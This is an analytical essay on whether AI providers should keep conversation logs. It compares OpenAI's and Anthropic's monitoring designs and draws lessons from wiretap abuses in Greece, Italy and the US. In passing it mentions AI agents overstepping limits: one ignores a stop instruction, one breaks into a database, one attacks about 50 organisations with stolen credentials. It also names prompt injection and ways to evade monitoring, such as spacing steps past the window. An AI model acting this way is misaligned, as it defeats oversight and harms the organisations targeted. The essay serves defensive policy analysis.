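Supporters of retention can reply that deleting logs also helps intruders. The Greek wiretapping lasted about ten months, and the phone company lacked the software that normally records use of its wiretapping functions. Bellovin and colleagues therefore asked for thorough logging and for control by two authorised parties, so that nobody could run the system alone.

A provider can keep records of who used a system without keeping what its customers wrote. For example, it could log every time an employee opened a conversation and still delete the conversation on schedule. That log would help it catch a dishonest reviewer but would be less useful against a careful thief with a stolen API key. If an attacker hid instructions in a document that a company's AI agent reads, the text could be the only evidence of how the attack worked.

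Records without content can be revealing too. Bellovin and colleagues cite researchers at AT&T who could recognise a caller with a new phone number from the pattern of numbers the person called. A provider that replaced its text logs with detailed records of each user's activity would reduce the danger without removing it.

The critics have some reason to distrust warnings that investigators will lose access to evidence. In 1992, an FBI unit predicted that wiretaps would be useless within three years because at most 40% would be intelligible. Abelson and colleagues found that police had instead become better at surveillance, as they gained access to far more data of other kinds. An AI provider that deletes its logs has fewer other sources to turn to. It could ask a business customer whose key was stolen for any copy it kept of the requests, but a customer planning an attack is unlikely to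 hand over the evidence.

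## The case for monitoring without the provider holding the content

A third group thinks the argument over retention is mostly about who holds the records. They believe the customer can keep the conversations while the provider's software scans them for patterns of misuse, and only a short warning needs to leave the customer's storage. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about building such systems at OpenAI, Tetali argues that people see a trade-off between safety and privacy because they assume safety requires broad access to users' data.

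OpenAI previewed a system of this kind, Private Safety Processing, on August 19, 2026. Anthropic announced its own, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. Both are for business customers who want zero data retention (ZDR), and both let software compare requests made at different times. They differ in what the provider learns when the software finds something.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

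Suppose the chemist's employer has a ZDR agreement with OpenAI. The model answers her question as before, and the existing safety systems check that exchange separately. The text then stays on infrastructure her employer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

OpenAI's automated systems analyze related exchanges together to detect people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise an attack as routine research. They are also meant to detect when an AI agent keeps working after its user has told it to stop.

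If the software detects a risk, the employer gets a full alert, while OpenAI gets only the category of activity and its severity. OpenAI uses these to decide whether to act against the account, and its staff cannot open the text even after a flag. The employer can investigate using its own records and, if it wants to appeal, can choose to send OpenAI the relevant conversations.

The exception for suspected child abuse images still applies, because American law requires OpenAI to report them.

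According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, whose security chief had endorsed Anthropic's retention rule in June. OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical paper in September. By early December, it had apparently published neither the paper nor any notice that the rollout had begun. Outsiders therefore cannot check how the software accesses the text or what it retains between scans.

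### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic developed its system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Many of them accepted the reasons for monitoring but could not let Anthropic's employees review their content. Some work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and their own staff already have the necessary training and clearance. Anthropic acknowledged that these businesses would also have had to notify all their own customers and update contracts if they added another company that stores sensitive data.

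Anthropic's new system puts prompts and responses in the customer's own cloud storage. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Automated systems then examine a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities, and for signs of stolen credentials. A window is useful when no single request would reveal the whole campaign, as in an operation that Anthropic described in September. An AI agent attacking roughly 50 organisations delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

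According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), when the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, a record that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can collect the record from storage or feed it into its existing software for tracking security alerts. The team then reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

If a customer buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, the cloud company, rather than Anthropic, operates the safeguards, including the scanning, and the data stays in the cloud company's environment. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company that turned on only the storage option would presumably still be subject to human review by the provider. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers pay their cloud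 company to store and transfer the data.

It is less clear who decides on a ban. Anthropic still applies its usage policy and enforcement systems to all traffic from customers with the temporary ZDR option, and can withdraw the option in response to misuse. Anthropic therefore probably makes the final decision about access under the new system too, but it may have to rely on the customer's account of what happened.

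The public beta opened on November 23 for eligible customers, with support for Microsoft's cloud to follow. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers eligible for the program have ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until December 31, 2026. After that, Amazon will keep all traffic to those models for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. Customers who want to avoid this have less than six weeks from the beta's opening to set up their own storage.

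| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | Customer's infrastructure; storage at OpenAI in development | Customer's cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | Customer | Customer, if it chooses this option |
| What reads the text | OpenAI's automated systems | Automated systems run by Anthropic or the cloud company |
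| What the provider learns | Category and severity of the activity | What the customer reports; unclear whether Anthropic also sees the flag |
| Who reviews a flag | Customer | Customer |
| Who decides on a ban | OpenAI | Probably Anthropic |
| Status in early December 2026 | Tests with early customers; no sign of the promised paper | Public beta |

OpenAI's design lets it act against a customer that denies any misuse, but it may have to act on only a category and a severity rating. Anthropic's design gives more weight to the judgement of people who can read the conversations, but they work for the organisation under suspicion.

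### What a customer-managed key protects

Both systems can use customer-managed keys, which the two companies already offer for other stored data. OpenAI generates a data key to encrypt the customer's content, and the customer's cloud account encrypts that data key with a master key it holds. To read the content later, OpenAI's systems need the customer's cloud account to decrypt the data key.

Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes a similar arrangement, in which the customer can check how Anthropic uses the key and remove its access. The key protects only certain data, and Anthropic does not use it to re-encrypt chats and files that existed before the customer turned it on. Anthropic's *Configure AWS KMS for CMEK* warns that turning on the key is permanent, and that Anthropic cannot recover the data if the customer deletes the key.

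An encryption key controlled by the customer protects well against someone who steals a disk or a backup, because the thief gets only scrambled text. It also stops a curious employee who can copy the stored files but cannot use the systems that decrypt them. A customer who learns of a break-in at the provider can revoke access and make the remaining encrypted data unreadable, but this doesn't protect text the intruder has already copied in readable form.

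The key does not protect against software that has permission to use it, and the monitoring software needs that permission to work. If an intruder took control of that software or slipped malicious code into an update, the customer's cloud would unlock the data as usual. The customer's audit log would record the use of the key, but that entry might look the same as one from an ordinary scan. One data key can also open many conversations, so the log may not show which ones the software read.

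A court order served on the customer can also expose the text despite the encryption, since the customer has both the text and the key. The customer at least knows about the demand and can contest it, which might not be possible if the order went to the provider. But a customer with full ZDR and no logs of its own would have nothing to hand over. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* noted in August that neither company had addressed whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs from a customer's servers.

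### The provider's software still reads the text

That article also raises the most important technical objection to both systems, which is that a company's software can read text even if its employees cannot. The scanning software has to decrypt the conversations wherever they are stored. At that point, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the criteria its software uses to classify something as unsafe.

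Moving the text to customers still reduces the danger from ordinary theft. An intruder who breaks into one customer's storage gets only that customer's conversations, whereas a central log could expose thousands of customers at once. But the monitoring software can read all of the stores, so it becomes a more valuable target than any one of them. The provider would have to protect the software's update process and credentials at least as carefully as it would have protected the log.

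The benefit also depends on what the customer had before. A bank whose conversations Anthropic would otherwise keep for 30 days gains control over them, but a bank that had ZDR now has to maintain and pay for a store of sensitive text. Some banks may protect that store better than Anthropic would, but a small company might not.

Tetali argues that encryption and specialised hardware can give customers stronger guarantees than a written policy. Such hardware isolates the software from the machine's operator and can prove to an outsider which program it is running. He also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved challenges. In these cases, someone may need to read the text or change the program that reads it. His talk is therefore better evidence that OpenAI is working on the problem than that it has solved it.

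CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade press article, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible. He says security companies have worked with derived signals for a generation, and the difficulty is verifying what the system does. He also points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. A customer should therefore ask what the software keeps between scans, because a detailed record of employees' activity could be almost as sensitive as their conversations.

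### When the customer is the problem

Customer review works best when the customer is a victim. A company whose API key has been stolen has a strong reason to stop the thief, and it can tell more easily than Anthropic which requests came from its own staff. The same applies when an AI agent exceeds its instructions and breaks into the company's internal database. In these cases, it may be better to alert the customer than a reviewer at Anthropic who knows little about the business.

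However, a thief who has also broken into the customer's cloud account might be able to read the alerts or delete the logs. A customer could reduce this risk by keeping the monitoring data in a separate account with its own credentials.

Attacks that involve several customers are harder still to detect. The hacktivist described in Anthropic's September report rotated between stolen keys, and each key's owner would have seen only part of the activity. Under OpenAI's system, staff might notice several customers triggering the same kind of warning in the same week, but could not compare the wording of the requests. The automated systems might be able to, since OpenAI says they are meant to catch coordination across accounts. It has not said whether this includes accounts belonging to different customers.

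The design is weakest when the customer is the attacker. A front company could receive a Safety Case, learn which of its activities the software had detected, and report that its staff were doing authorised security testing. OpenAI says it receives its own signal and can act without the customer's agreement. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still block some dangerous requests, and both companies limit these arrangements to eligible customers. A criminal group would probably find it easier to steal an approved company's key than to get approved itself, so the lack of independent review may matter less for banks than it would for the public.

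A customer may also ignore its alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to provide the staff to handle them. It also notes that the design feedback came from a self-selected group of large buyers. These companies already employ people to investigate security warnings. A smaller firm might leave a Safety Case unread for weeks, and it is unclear what Anthropic would do if the firm never replied.

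An attacker might also evade monitoring by spacing out the steps of an attack. When Anthropic announced the system, it had not said how long the monitoring window was, though the comparison article reported that customers would have to keep 30 days of data. If the window is 30 days and the software retains nothing older, it could never examine two steps together if they were taken five weeks apart. Anthropic's own 30-day log has the same weakness.

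False alarms create a different problem, because OpenAI's staff can check the conversations only if the customer chooses to disclose them. A law firm flagged by mistake might have to either accept a restriction or show OpenAI the client documents it was trying to keep private. It could send a written explanation instead, but OpenAI couldn't check it against the original text.

The new arrangements also benefit employees less than employers. If the chemist's questions about toxicity trigger an alert, people at her own company may read them. She might prefer that a stranger at OpenAI read them, since her colleagues can more easily connect the questions to her. Many employers already monitor their staff for theft or sabotage, and Anthropic's customers wanted help extending that monitoring to AI agents. Employers could also use a log built to catch hackers to find out which workers are looking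 for another job.

### Consumers are left out

Neither system covers ordinary chatbot users. Axios reports that Private Safety Processing is not for OpenAI's consumer plans, including the paid ones, and that those users' data settings have not changed. Anthropic's system is for eligible organisations, and the company still keeps chats from its consumer apps under their existing rules.

This results partly from the design. A large bank has its own cloud storage, encryption keys and security team, which an individual lacks. Even if someone could store their chats at home, sending a warning about planned violence to the person planning it would make little sense. Consumers also usually want their history on several devices, which is easiest if the provider stores it.

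As a result, people worried about a record of their questions on abortion or protests gain nothing from either system. They could use a business product through an employer, but the employer would then control the data. The third view offers a reasonable compromise for large organisations, but it does little to settle the dispute between the other two views for everyone else.

### Keeping only counts and summaries

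A lighter approach is to discard the text and keep a little information about it. Anthropic already does this to some extent by retaining the results of its safety classifiers, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, so that it can enforce its usage policy. As the example of reworded requests showed, a count of flags can be enough to identify an account that keeps testing the safeguards.

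Summaries preserve more. In *Clio* (2024), Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having its analysts read individual conversations. It works in several steps:

- Claude writes a short summary of each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details.
- The system groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group.
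- It drops groups that come from too few accounts or conversations.
- Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information before analysts see them.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. In their privacy tests, Claude rated how much identifying information remained after each stage and found little in the final descriptions. These results are encouraging, but a model did both the redacting and the rating. The method also sets no mathematical limit on what a determined person could work out from the descriptions.

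Clio can find misuse that classifiers miss. Anthropic used it to discover a network of accounts that produced spam to manipulate search results, although no single conversation broke the rules. To remove the accounts, Anthropic needed a way to trace the group back to its members, which the anonymous descriptions alone did not provide. Clio's minimum group size also hides unusual behaviour, so it may miss a lone attacker whose questions nobody else is asking. Clio is therefore more useful for discovering new kinds of abuse than for catching one skilled intruder.

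Clio is not a replacement for zero data retention (ZDR) either. It has to read conversations to summarise them, and when Anthropic published the method, it excluded organisations with zero-retention agreements. A provider could run a similar program while processing each request and then delete the text. But to follow a suspect over time, it would need to keep summaries by account, as in Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation of computer use. A thief or an investigator could learn much more from those than from Clio's group descriptions.

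Mistakes are also harder to correct after the text is gone. A provider could keep only the counts while the customer kept the conversations for a few weeks in case of a dispute. OpenAI's system comes close to this if its software does not build up detailed records between scans.

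## Telephone networks built for wiretapping and their early abuse

The dispute over AI records depends partly on whether access built for one party stays with that party. Telephone companies have the longest experience with this problem, because many countries require them to be able to tap lines for the authorities. Two European cases of abuse date from the 2000s, well before the Salt Typhoon hackers entered American networks. In Greece, intruders took over a mobile network's wiretapping function and used it on the prime minister. In Italy, a phone company's own security staff looked up people's call records for private purposes.

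### How a lawful wiretap works

A telephone switch is a computer that connects one line to another. Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair* (2007), explain how the authorities tap a call on the AXE, a switch made by the Swedish company Ericsson:

1. A police officer obtains a warrant from a court and presents it to the phone company.
2. An employee enters the target's number in a program called the interception management system, which keeps a record of the request.
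3. The management system passes the number to a second program, inside the switch, that does the tapping.
4. When the target makes or receives a call, this second program copies the conversation and sends the copy to a line that the police use.
5. An auditor can later compare the list of requests with the list of active taps. A number that appears only among the active taps suggests that someone is listening without a warrant.

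The switch needs the conversation in readable form to do this. Mobile networks encrypt a call between the handset and the base station, but it then travels unencrypted through the company's equipment, so anyone who controls the switch can listen as easily as the police can. Encrypting the call all the way from one caller to the other would make lawful wiretaps very difficult.

### Vodafone's unused wiretapping function

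Ericsson sold this system in parts. Schneier (2006), in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, quoted a Wall Street Journal report that some basic elements came preinstalled, but a phone company had to pay millions of dollars for the hardware, software and passwords to activate them. Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, had not paid, but a routine upgrade in early 2003 put the copying program on its switches without the management system that normally controlled it and recorded its use.

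Vodafone had no lawful use for the program at the time. According to Neos Kosmos, a Greek-Australian newspaper that carried an investigation by the Athens daily Kathimerini, Greece had no legal framework for wiretaps of this kind until March 2005. For about two years, the switches at the centre of the network could copy any call, and nobody at Vodafone had a reason to check whether they were.

Between 4 and 10 August 2004, just before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed hidden software on three of Vodafone's AXE exchanges. They exploited a feature that lets technicians change an exchange's software without a restart, which would cut off calls, including emergency ones. The software consists of about 1,760 modules, each with spare space for corrections. To change a module, a technician replaces one of its instructions with a jump to new code in the spare space. The intruders altered 29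 modules this way so that the exchanges would start wiretaps directly, without a request from any management system.

The intruders began entering phone numbers on 9 August. Whenever a targeted phone made or received a call, the switch sent an exact copy of the call to one of 14 prepaid mobile phones, which investigators later called shadow phones. It also sent automated text messages with the target's location. The intruders could listen on the shadow phones and probably recorded the calls, though nobody has found any recordings.

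The list of about 100 people included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior naval staff, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy.

The intruders worked hard to hide the wiretapping. The copying program would normally have entered each tapped number in an official register on the switch, but their code kept the numbers in its own part of the memory. They altered the command that lists active programs so that it left out the ones involved in wiretapping. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that they also altered the command technicians use to check whether a module has changed. To control the wiretapping later, the intruders could type an ordinary command followed by six spaces. The switch would then stop logging their actions, turn off the alarm that should have reported that logging had stopped, and accept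 wiretapping commands.

### A failed update exposes the taps

On 24 January 2005, the intruders made a mistake while updating their software. Text messages from another phone company's customers stopped arriving, and the switch automatically generated a failure report. The fault occurred at a fourth exchange, where the intruders had installed their code in October but had not yet used it to monitor anyone.

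Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate what looked like an ordinary fault. The switches regularly saved copies of all their programs and data, and Ericsson's engineers found the tapped numbers in these copies. They then reconstructed the hidden software, about 6,500 lines of code. Investigators could use older copies, which Vodafone and Ericsson had held for months without examining, to work out when the tapping had started, whose phones the intruders had tapped, and whom those people had talked to and for how long.

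Ericsson told Vodafone about the software on 4 March, and Vodafone's chief executive ordered its removal on 8 March. The tapping had lasted about seven months, rather less than the ten that Bellovin and colleagues gave. Investigators then lost much of what might have identified the intruders:

- Removing the software almost certainly warned them, so the police lost the chance to locate the shadow phones while they were in use. A timeline published with *The Athens Affair* has these phones making no calls after 4 March, so the warning may have come even earlier.
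- The exchanges kept their transaction logs, which might have recorded the installation, for only five days. Storage was short, and Vodafone gave priority to billing data.
- In July 2005, with the investigation under way, Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers through which staff reached the exchanges. This erased the access logs, and Vodafone had kept no backups, contrary to its own policy.
- Vodafone destroyed the visitors' books covering the day of the failed update when their six-month retention period ended. According to a state report, the last person to access the exchange before the fault had used a visitor's badge.

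The company's head of network planning, Costas Tsalikidis, was found hanged on 9 March, the day after the removal. Nobody has established what part he played, if any. The Press Project, a Greek news site, reports that the European Court of Human Rights later condemned the investigation of his death as inadequate.

In December 2006, the Greek communications privacy regulator fined Vodafone €76 million for failing to protect its network. The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps* reports that 106 phones were tapped and that Vodafone planned to challenge the decision in court. Prevelakis and Spinellis thought that punishing the victims of an intrusion would encourage other companies to hide their own intrusions. They preferred aviation's approach, in which outside agencies closely monitor manufacturers and airlines to prevent accidents.

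### Who was responsible

In 2007, the perpetrators were still unknown. The skills were available locally, because the Greek company Intracom had written much of the AXE's software for Ericsson over the previous 15 years. One of the four exchanges was on Intracom's premises. Prevelakis and Spinellis found no conclusive evidence that anyone inside Vodafone had helped. In 2006, however, the regulator had called insiders' participation "absolutely necessary" at some stages of the operation.

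The best lead came from the shadow phones. Investigators traced four of them to a shop in Piraeus, near Athens, whose manager linked the purchase to the wife of a CIA officer at the US embassy. According to The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015), someone later moved the SIM card from one of these phones to a phone registered to the embassy. Investigators also found more than 40 calls to and from the embassy.

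Greece issued an arrest warrant for the officer in February 2015. The monitoring group Statewatch reported that a prosecutor proposed in October 2016 that he stand trial for spying. According to Greek Reporter, she also asked the court to exempt him and his wife from the phone-tapping charges. In *Case of Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights said it had no information on how the criminal investigation into the wiretapping had ended. Apparently, no court has convicted anyone of the wiretapping.

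A former senior US intelligence official gave The Intercept a fuller account on condition of anonymity. The official said the NSA installed the taps with the Greek government's approval, to watch for terrorists during the Olympics. According to the official, the NSA promised to remove the taps afterwards but left them in place and turned them on again without telling the CIA's chief in Athens. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden confirm that NSA hackers had targeted Greek communications providers in preparation for the Games. The dates are also consistent with the official's account, since the intruders removed some of their software on 28 September and installed more within a week.

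The list of targets is harder to explain, because The Independent's report implies that the tapping of officials began just before the Games, when the system was supposedly being used only to find terrorists. The traced phones are good evidence of a link to the embassy. The claim that the NSA ran the operation is plausible, but it depends heavily on anonymous sources, and the agency declined to comment. If the claim is right, this was function creep as well as an intrusion, because wiretaps that the Greek government had approved for use on others were used on the government itself.

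Intelligence agencies look for interception functions like those abused in Athens. The Intercept describes a secret NSA presentation from 2012 about exploiting other countries' lawful interception systems. At the time, the agency had about 60 ways to recognise data from the companies and industry groups that develop such systems, including Ericsson.

### Telecom Italia's security staff

People at Telecom Italia could misuse its records without writing any hidden code. A company representative told a hearing of the Senato della Repubblica (2006) that Italian phone companies must carry out wiretaps and supply complete call histories when magistrates order them to. The companies therefore need staff and systems that can find out who called whom.

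A group within the security departments of Telecom Italia and the tyre maker Pirelli, which had the same chairman, compiled secret files on politicians, bankers, journalists, business rivals and footballers. Its leader was Giuliano Tavaroli, who moved from Pirelli to Telecom Italia in March 2003.

The Tribunale di Milano's *Sentenza n. 9749/2012* (2012), a civil judgment, describes two searches of the call records of Christian Vieri, one of the footballers. A private investigator testified that Tavaroli, then still at Pirelli, had hired him around 2000 on behalf of Vieri's club, Inter Milan. The investigator obtained lists of Vieri's incoming and outgoing calls and matched the numbers to their owners. Between 2002 and 2004, on her manager's instructions, an employee of the company's mobile business looked through Vieri's calls on the computer in the manager's office and wrote down the numbers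 that came up most often. Tavaroli said he had asked the manager for help, and testified that the purpose was to decide whether to use Vieri in a Pirelli advertising campaign.

Telecom Italia argued that Tavaroli had acted for private reasons outside his duties. The court held the company liable anyway, because Italian law makes an employer liable if an employee's job made the wrongdoing possible or easier. It awarded Vieri about €1 million. Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site, reports that an appeal court upheld the liability but cut the damages to €80,000, with Inter jointly liable for half.

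It is doubtful that the group tapped the phones of more than 5,000 people, a figure that popular accounts often repeat and that appears to come from press reports. In Vieri's case, the investigator described the work around 2000 as searching call records, not intercepting calls. Such records can still expose an affair or a journalist's source.

In early 2013, a Milan court convicted seven people in the criminal case and sentenced one of them to seven and a half years in prison, Blitz Quotidiano reported. The court set compensation for victims at €12 million. It also treated Telecom Italia as a victim and ordered the defendants to pay the company a provisional €10 million. These first-instance verdicts were open to appeal. Tavaroli had already accepted a plea bargain of just over four years. Blitz Quotidiano also reported that another judge had earlier discharged an official of Italy's military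 intelligence service, partly on the merits but also because of state secrecy and expired time limits. The courts therefore never fully examined how far the state was involved.

Vieri learned about the searches from the news in September 2006, at least two years after the last of them. Other discoveries came about partly by chance. Blitz Quotidiano describes a separate investigation that grew out of a couple's legal separation in Rome. The wife knew about phone calls that she could only have learned of from phone company records. A lawyer for two former executives insisted that the company had found and reported the system in question itself in June 2006, and Blitz Quotidiano quotes him as saying that the system had nothing to do with the secret files.

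### Whether better controls would have worked

One could argue that the companies ran their systems badly and that careful ones would have kept control. Logging and proper procedures were indeed severely lacking in Greece, according to Spinellis's *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*.

In the Greek case, the most useful precaution would have been to leave out the copying program until Vodafone had a lawful use for it. The intruders would then have had to write that part themselves, and they might have failed or introduced more faults for someone to notice. But Greece legalised such wiretaps in March 2005 and Vodafone ordered the full system that October, so the program would soon have been on the switches anyway.

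Buying the management system earlier would probably have helped less than The Intercept suggests. It treats the missing system as the opening the NSA needed, because there was no audit trail. However, an audit compares the requests with the official register of taps, and the intruders' code kept its numbers out of that register, so both lists would have omitted the prime minister. The intruders could also control what the switch displayed, so an audit was only as reliable as the machine that produced the lists.

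A check from outside the switch had a much better chance of detecting the tapping. Prevelakis and Spinellis suggest regularly examining the saved copies on a separate computer that the intruders could not alter. They also note that every call by a target triggered a call to a shadow phone, and that statistical analysis of the call records might have revealed this pattern. Phone companies already ran such analyses for marketing. Weekly checks could have reduced seven months of tapping to a week or two, though the intruders could still have overheard a good deal from the prime minister in that time. Better handling of the discovery would have improved the chances of catching them.

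The reply is much weaker for Telecom Italia's secret files. Logging works if the person who reads the logs is honest, but the head of security was running the scheme. A log of the second search might also have shown the wrong person's name, because the employee used her manager's computer. Requiring two people to approve each search, as Bellovin and colleagues recommended for wiretaps, would not have been enough either, because a manager and a subordinate both took part. The second person would have needed to be independent of the first.

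Senior management may not have been a reliable check. According to Blitz Quotidiano, a preliminary judge in Milan concluded that Telecom Italia and Pirelli had known what was going on, and called it "a very serious intrusion into peoples' private lives". She reached this conclusion at an early stage of the case, and it did not convict any executive. But if she was right, only someone outside the company could have stopped the searches, such as a regulator with direct access to the logs. A rule that customers must eventually learn who looked up their records would also have helped, since Vieri could have complained years earlier.

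Internal controls worked better in a smaller case. Police in Naples arrested two Telecom Italia employees and a security guard on suspicion of extracting people's call records without their knowledge. The two employees worked in the unit that handles requests from the courts, so they had the access that lawful interception requires. Blitz Quotidiano reports that Telecom Italia's own security department worked with the police on the investigation. The reporting covers only the arrests, but the case suggests that a company can catch dishonest staff when its security managers are not among them.

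Keeping fewer records would have protected people in Italy more than in Greece. Tavaroli's group could not have searched call histories that the company had already deleted, although the duty to supply them to magistrates limited how much it could delete. The Athens intruders copied conversations as they took place, so they could have continued even if Vodafone had deleted all its customers' old call records. Deleting the records would also have made Vodafone less likely to notice the calls to the shadow phones.

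## American wiretap systems and the Salt Typhoon intrusions

Vodafone Greece had wiretapping software on its switches before it had any lawful use for it. In the United States, a 1994 law called CALEA requires carriers to be able to tap calls. Congress passed it because it feared that rapid changes in telephone technology would leave the police unable to carry out authorised wiretaps.

### What CALEA requires

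The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates American carriers and writes the rules that put the law into practice. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) summarises what section 103 of CALEA requires a carrier to be able to do:

- intercept a particular subscriber's communications;
- provide call-identifying information, such as the origin and destination of a call, if it is reasonably available;
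- deliver both to the government;
- do this unobtrusively, while protecting communications that the authorities have no right to intercept and information about the surveillance itself.

Section 103 does not allow the police to demand or forbid a particular design. A carrier complies if it follows a published industry standard. Shared standards probably help intruders, since someone who has studied one carrier's wiretap system will know something about the others.

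In 2005, the FCC extended the law to companies that provide broadband over their own facilities and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary phone network. It relied on a clause covering services that replace a substantial portion of local telephone service.

Section 105 requires a carrier to ensure that anyone who intercepts calls or obtains call-identifying information within its "switching premises" has lawful authorisation. EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, reads this as a duty to protect phone data from hackers. The FCC adopted the same reading in January 2025 and reversed it ten months later.

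### The list of surveillance orders at Google

A company that carries out surveillance orders needs a record of them, and that record can be worth stealing even if the thief never hears a call. Google learned this after a break-in it detected in December 2009. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed that attackers in China had stolen intellectual property and targeted at least twenty other large companies, but it did not mention surveillance orders.

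Three years later, *Chinese hackers who breached Google gained access to sensitive data* (Nakashima, 2013) reported that the intruders had also reached a database with years of information about such orders. It covered thousands of orders from judges around the country to monitor suspects' email. The most sensitive were classified orders from the court that applies the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the law on surveillance of foreign spies and other agents of foreign powers. The intruders had tricked an employee into clicking a link that installed malicious software, and had been inside Google's servers for at least a year.

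A foreign intelligence service could use such a list to learn which of its agents the FBI had noticed. It could then get them out of the country and destroy evidence, or leave them in place and feed the FBI false information. An agent's absence from the list would also be useful, but less conclusive, because the FBI might be watching the agent by other means.

David Aucsmith, a senior director at Microsoft, described this logic at a conference a month before the report. An intelligence service that wants to know whether its agents have been discovered can break into the FBI, which is presumably difficult, or into a company that has received the court orders. He called the second option "brilliant counterintelligence" and said that attackers had looked for accounts under wiretap orders at Microsoft. Microsoft disputed that the campaign had compromised its servers, and Aucsmith then said he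 had not meant to cite any specific company findings. His reasoning is still sound, but his remarks are weak evidence of a second breach.

The account of the Google database comes from current and former officials, most of them anonymous, and both Google and the FBI declined to comment. The officials did not know how much the intruders had learned. The FBI checked, among other things, whether people under surveillance had switched to other means of communication, and found no damage to national security. That is only partly reassuring, because an intelligence service that decided to deceive the FBI would have told its agents to carry on as before. Google and the government argued for months over whether the FBI could see the technical logs, and Google turned away an agent who had travelled to its headquarters to investigate.

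### What officials confirmed about Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government links to China, which denies responsibility. The FBI began investigating the group's intrusions into phone companies in the late spring and early summer of 2024, and the public learned of them that autumn.

In November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, confirmed in a joint statement that the hackers had broken into several telecommunications companies. They described three kinds of loss:

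- The hackers stole customers' call records.
- They compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics.
- They copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement.

In December, Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser at the White House, said that the hackers seemed to have used call records to work out who owned which phone. If the owner interested the Chinese government, they then spied on that person's texts and calls. The records were therefore useful for choosing victims as well as for mapping their contacts. *Chinese hacking campaign hit a 9th U.S. telecom firm, White House says* (Tucker, 2024) reports that Neuberger could not say how many Americans were affected, but that a "large number" were in the Washington and Virginia area.

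Early that month, officials said that at least eight American companies and a few dozen countries had been affected. They estimated that the campaign had been under way for one to two years, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A ninth company found that it was a victim after the government published advice on how to look for the hackers. If a large carrier can miss an intrusion until someone tells it what to look for, the count of nine is probably too low.

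The hackers got in by several routes, and the FCC later concluded that they had exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses rather than zero-days (previously undisclosed flaws). They often targeted features specific to Cisco network equipment. According to Neuberger, a single administrator account at one company had access to more than 100,000 routers, so the hackers could reach much of the network once they had taken over that account.

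Neuberger also warned that investigators might never learn the full extent of the breach. According to The Record's *US adds 9th telecom company to list of known Salt Typhoon targets*, the hackers had erased some traces of their activity, and some companies had not kept adequate logs. Investigators in Greece had the same problem.

It is also unclear when the hackers left, or whether they all have. In December 2024, CISA's Jeff Greene said the government could not be certain it had evicted them, because it did not know everything they were doing. When the FCC reviewed the matter in November 2025, it said some of the flaws the group had targeted were still being exploited.

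### What newspapers added

In their statements, the officials gave the number of companies but did not name them. The names AT&T, Verizon, Lumen and T-Mobile come mainly from press reports. US Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to all four companies to request information.

Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reported about 80 affected providers worldwide. Citing earlier media reports, it said the hackers had accessed the communications of about 150 high-value targets, including people connected to Donald Trump, then the president-elect. The FBI had not publicly named any victims. These figures are plausible but less certain than the three losses in the joint statement.

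*US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) cites a former official who said the hackers had used SS7, an old protocol that phone networks use to exchange information about calls, for some early reconnaissance. That official and another said the hackers had not used SS7 to break into the networks.

Gallagher also describes a June 2022 report that CISA had commissioned and then withheld for four years. The report warned that American networks "can be readily compromised from anywhere in the world" and identified SS7 as one of the weaknesses. Senator Ron Wyden argued that publishing it immediately would have given Congress time to require better security and prevent the hacks. But if the two officials are right, fixing SS7 alone would not have kept the hackers out. Congress might not have acted in time either, since two senators who responded to the hacks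 in September 2026 proposed only voluntary standards.

In August 2026, a congressional investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data centre space or network connections in the United States, and that one of their networks appeared in routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). This deserves investigation, but internet traffic passes through many companies' networks, so a route alone doesn't show that the carrier helped the hackers.

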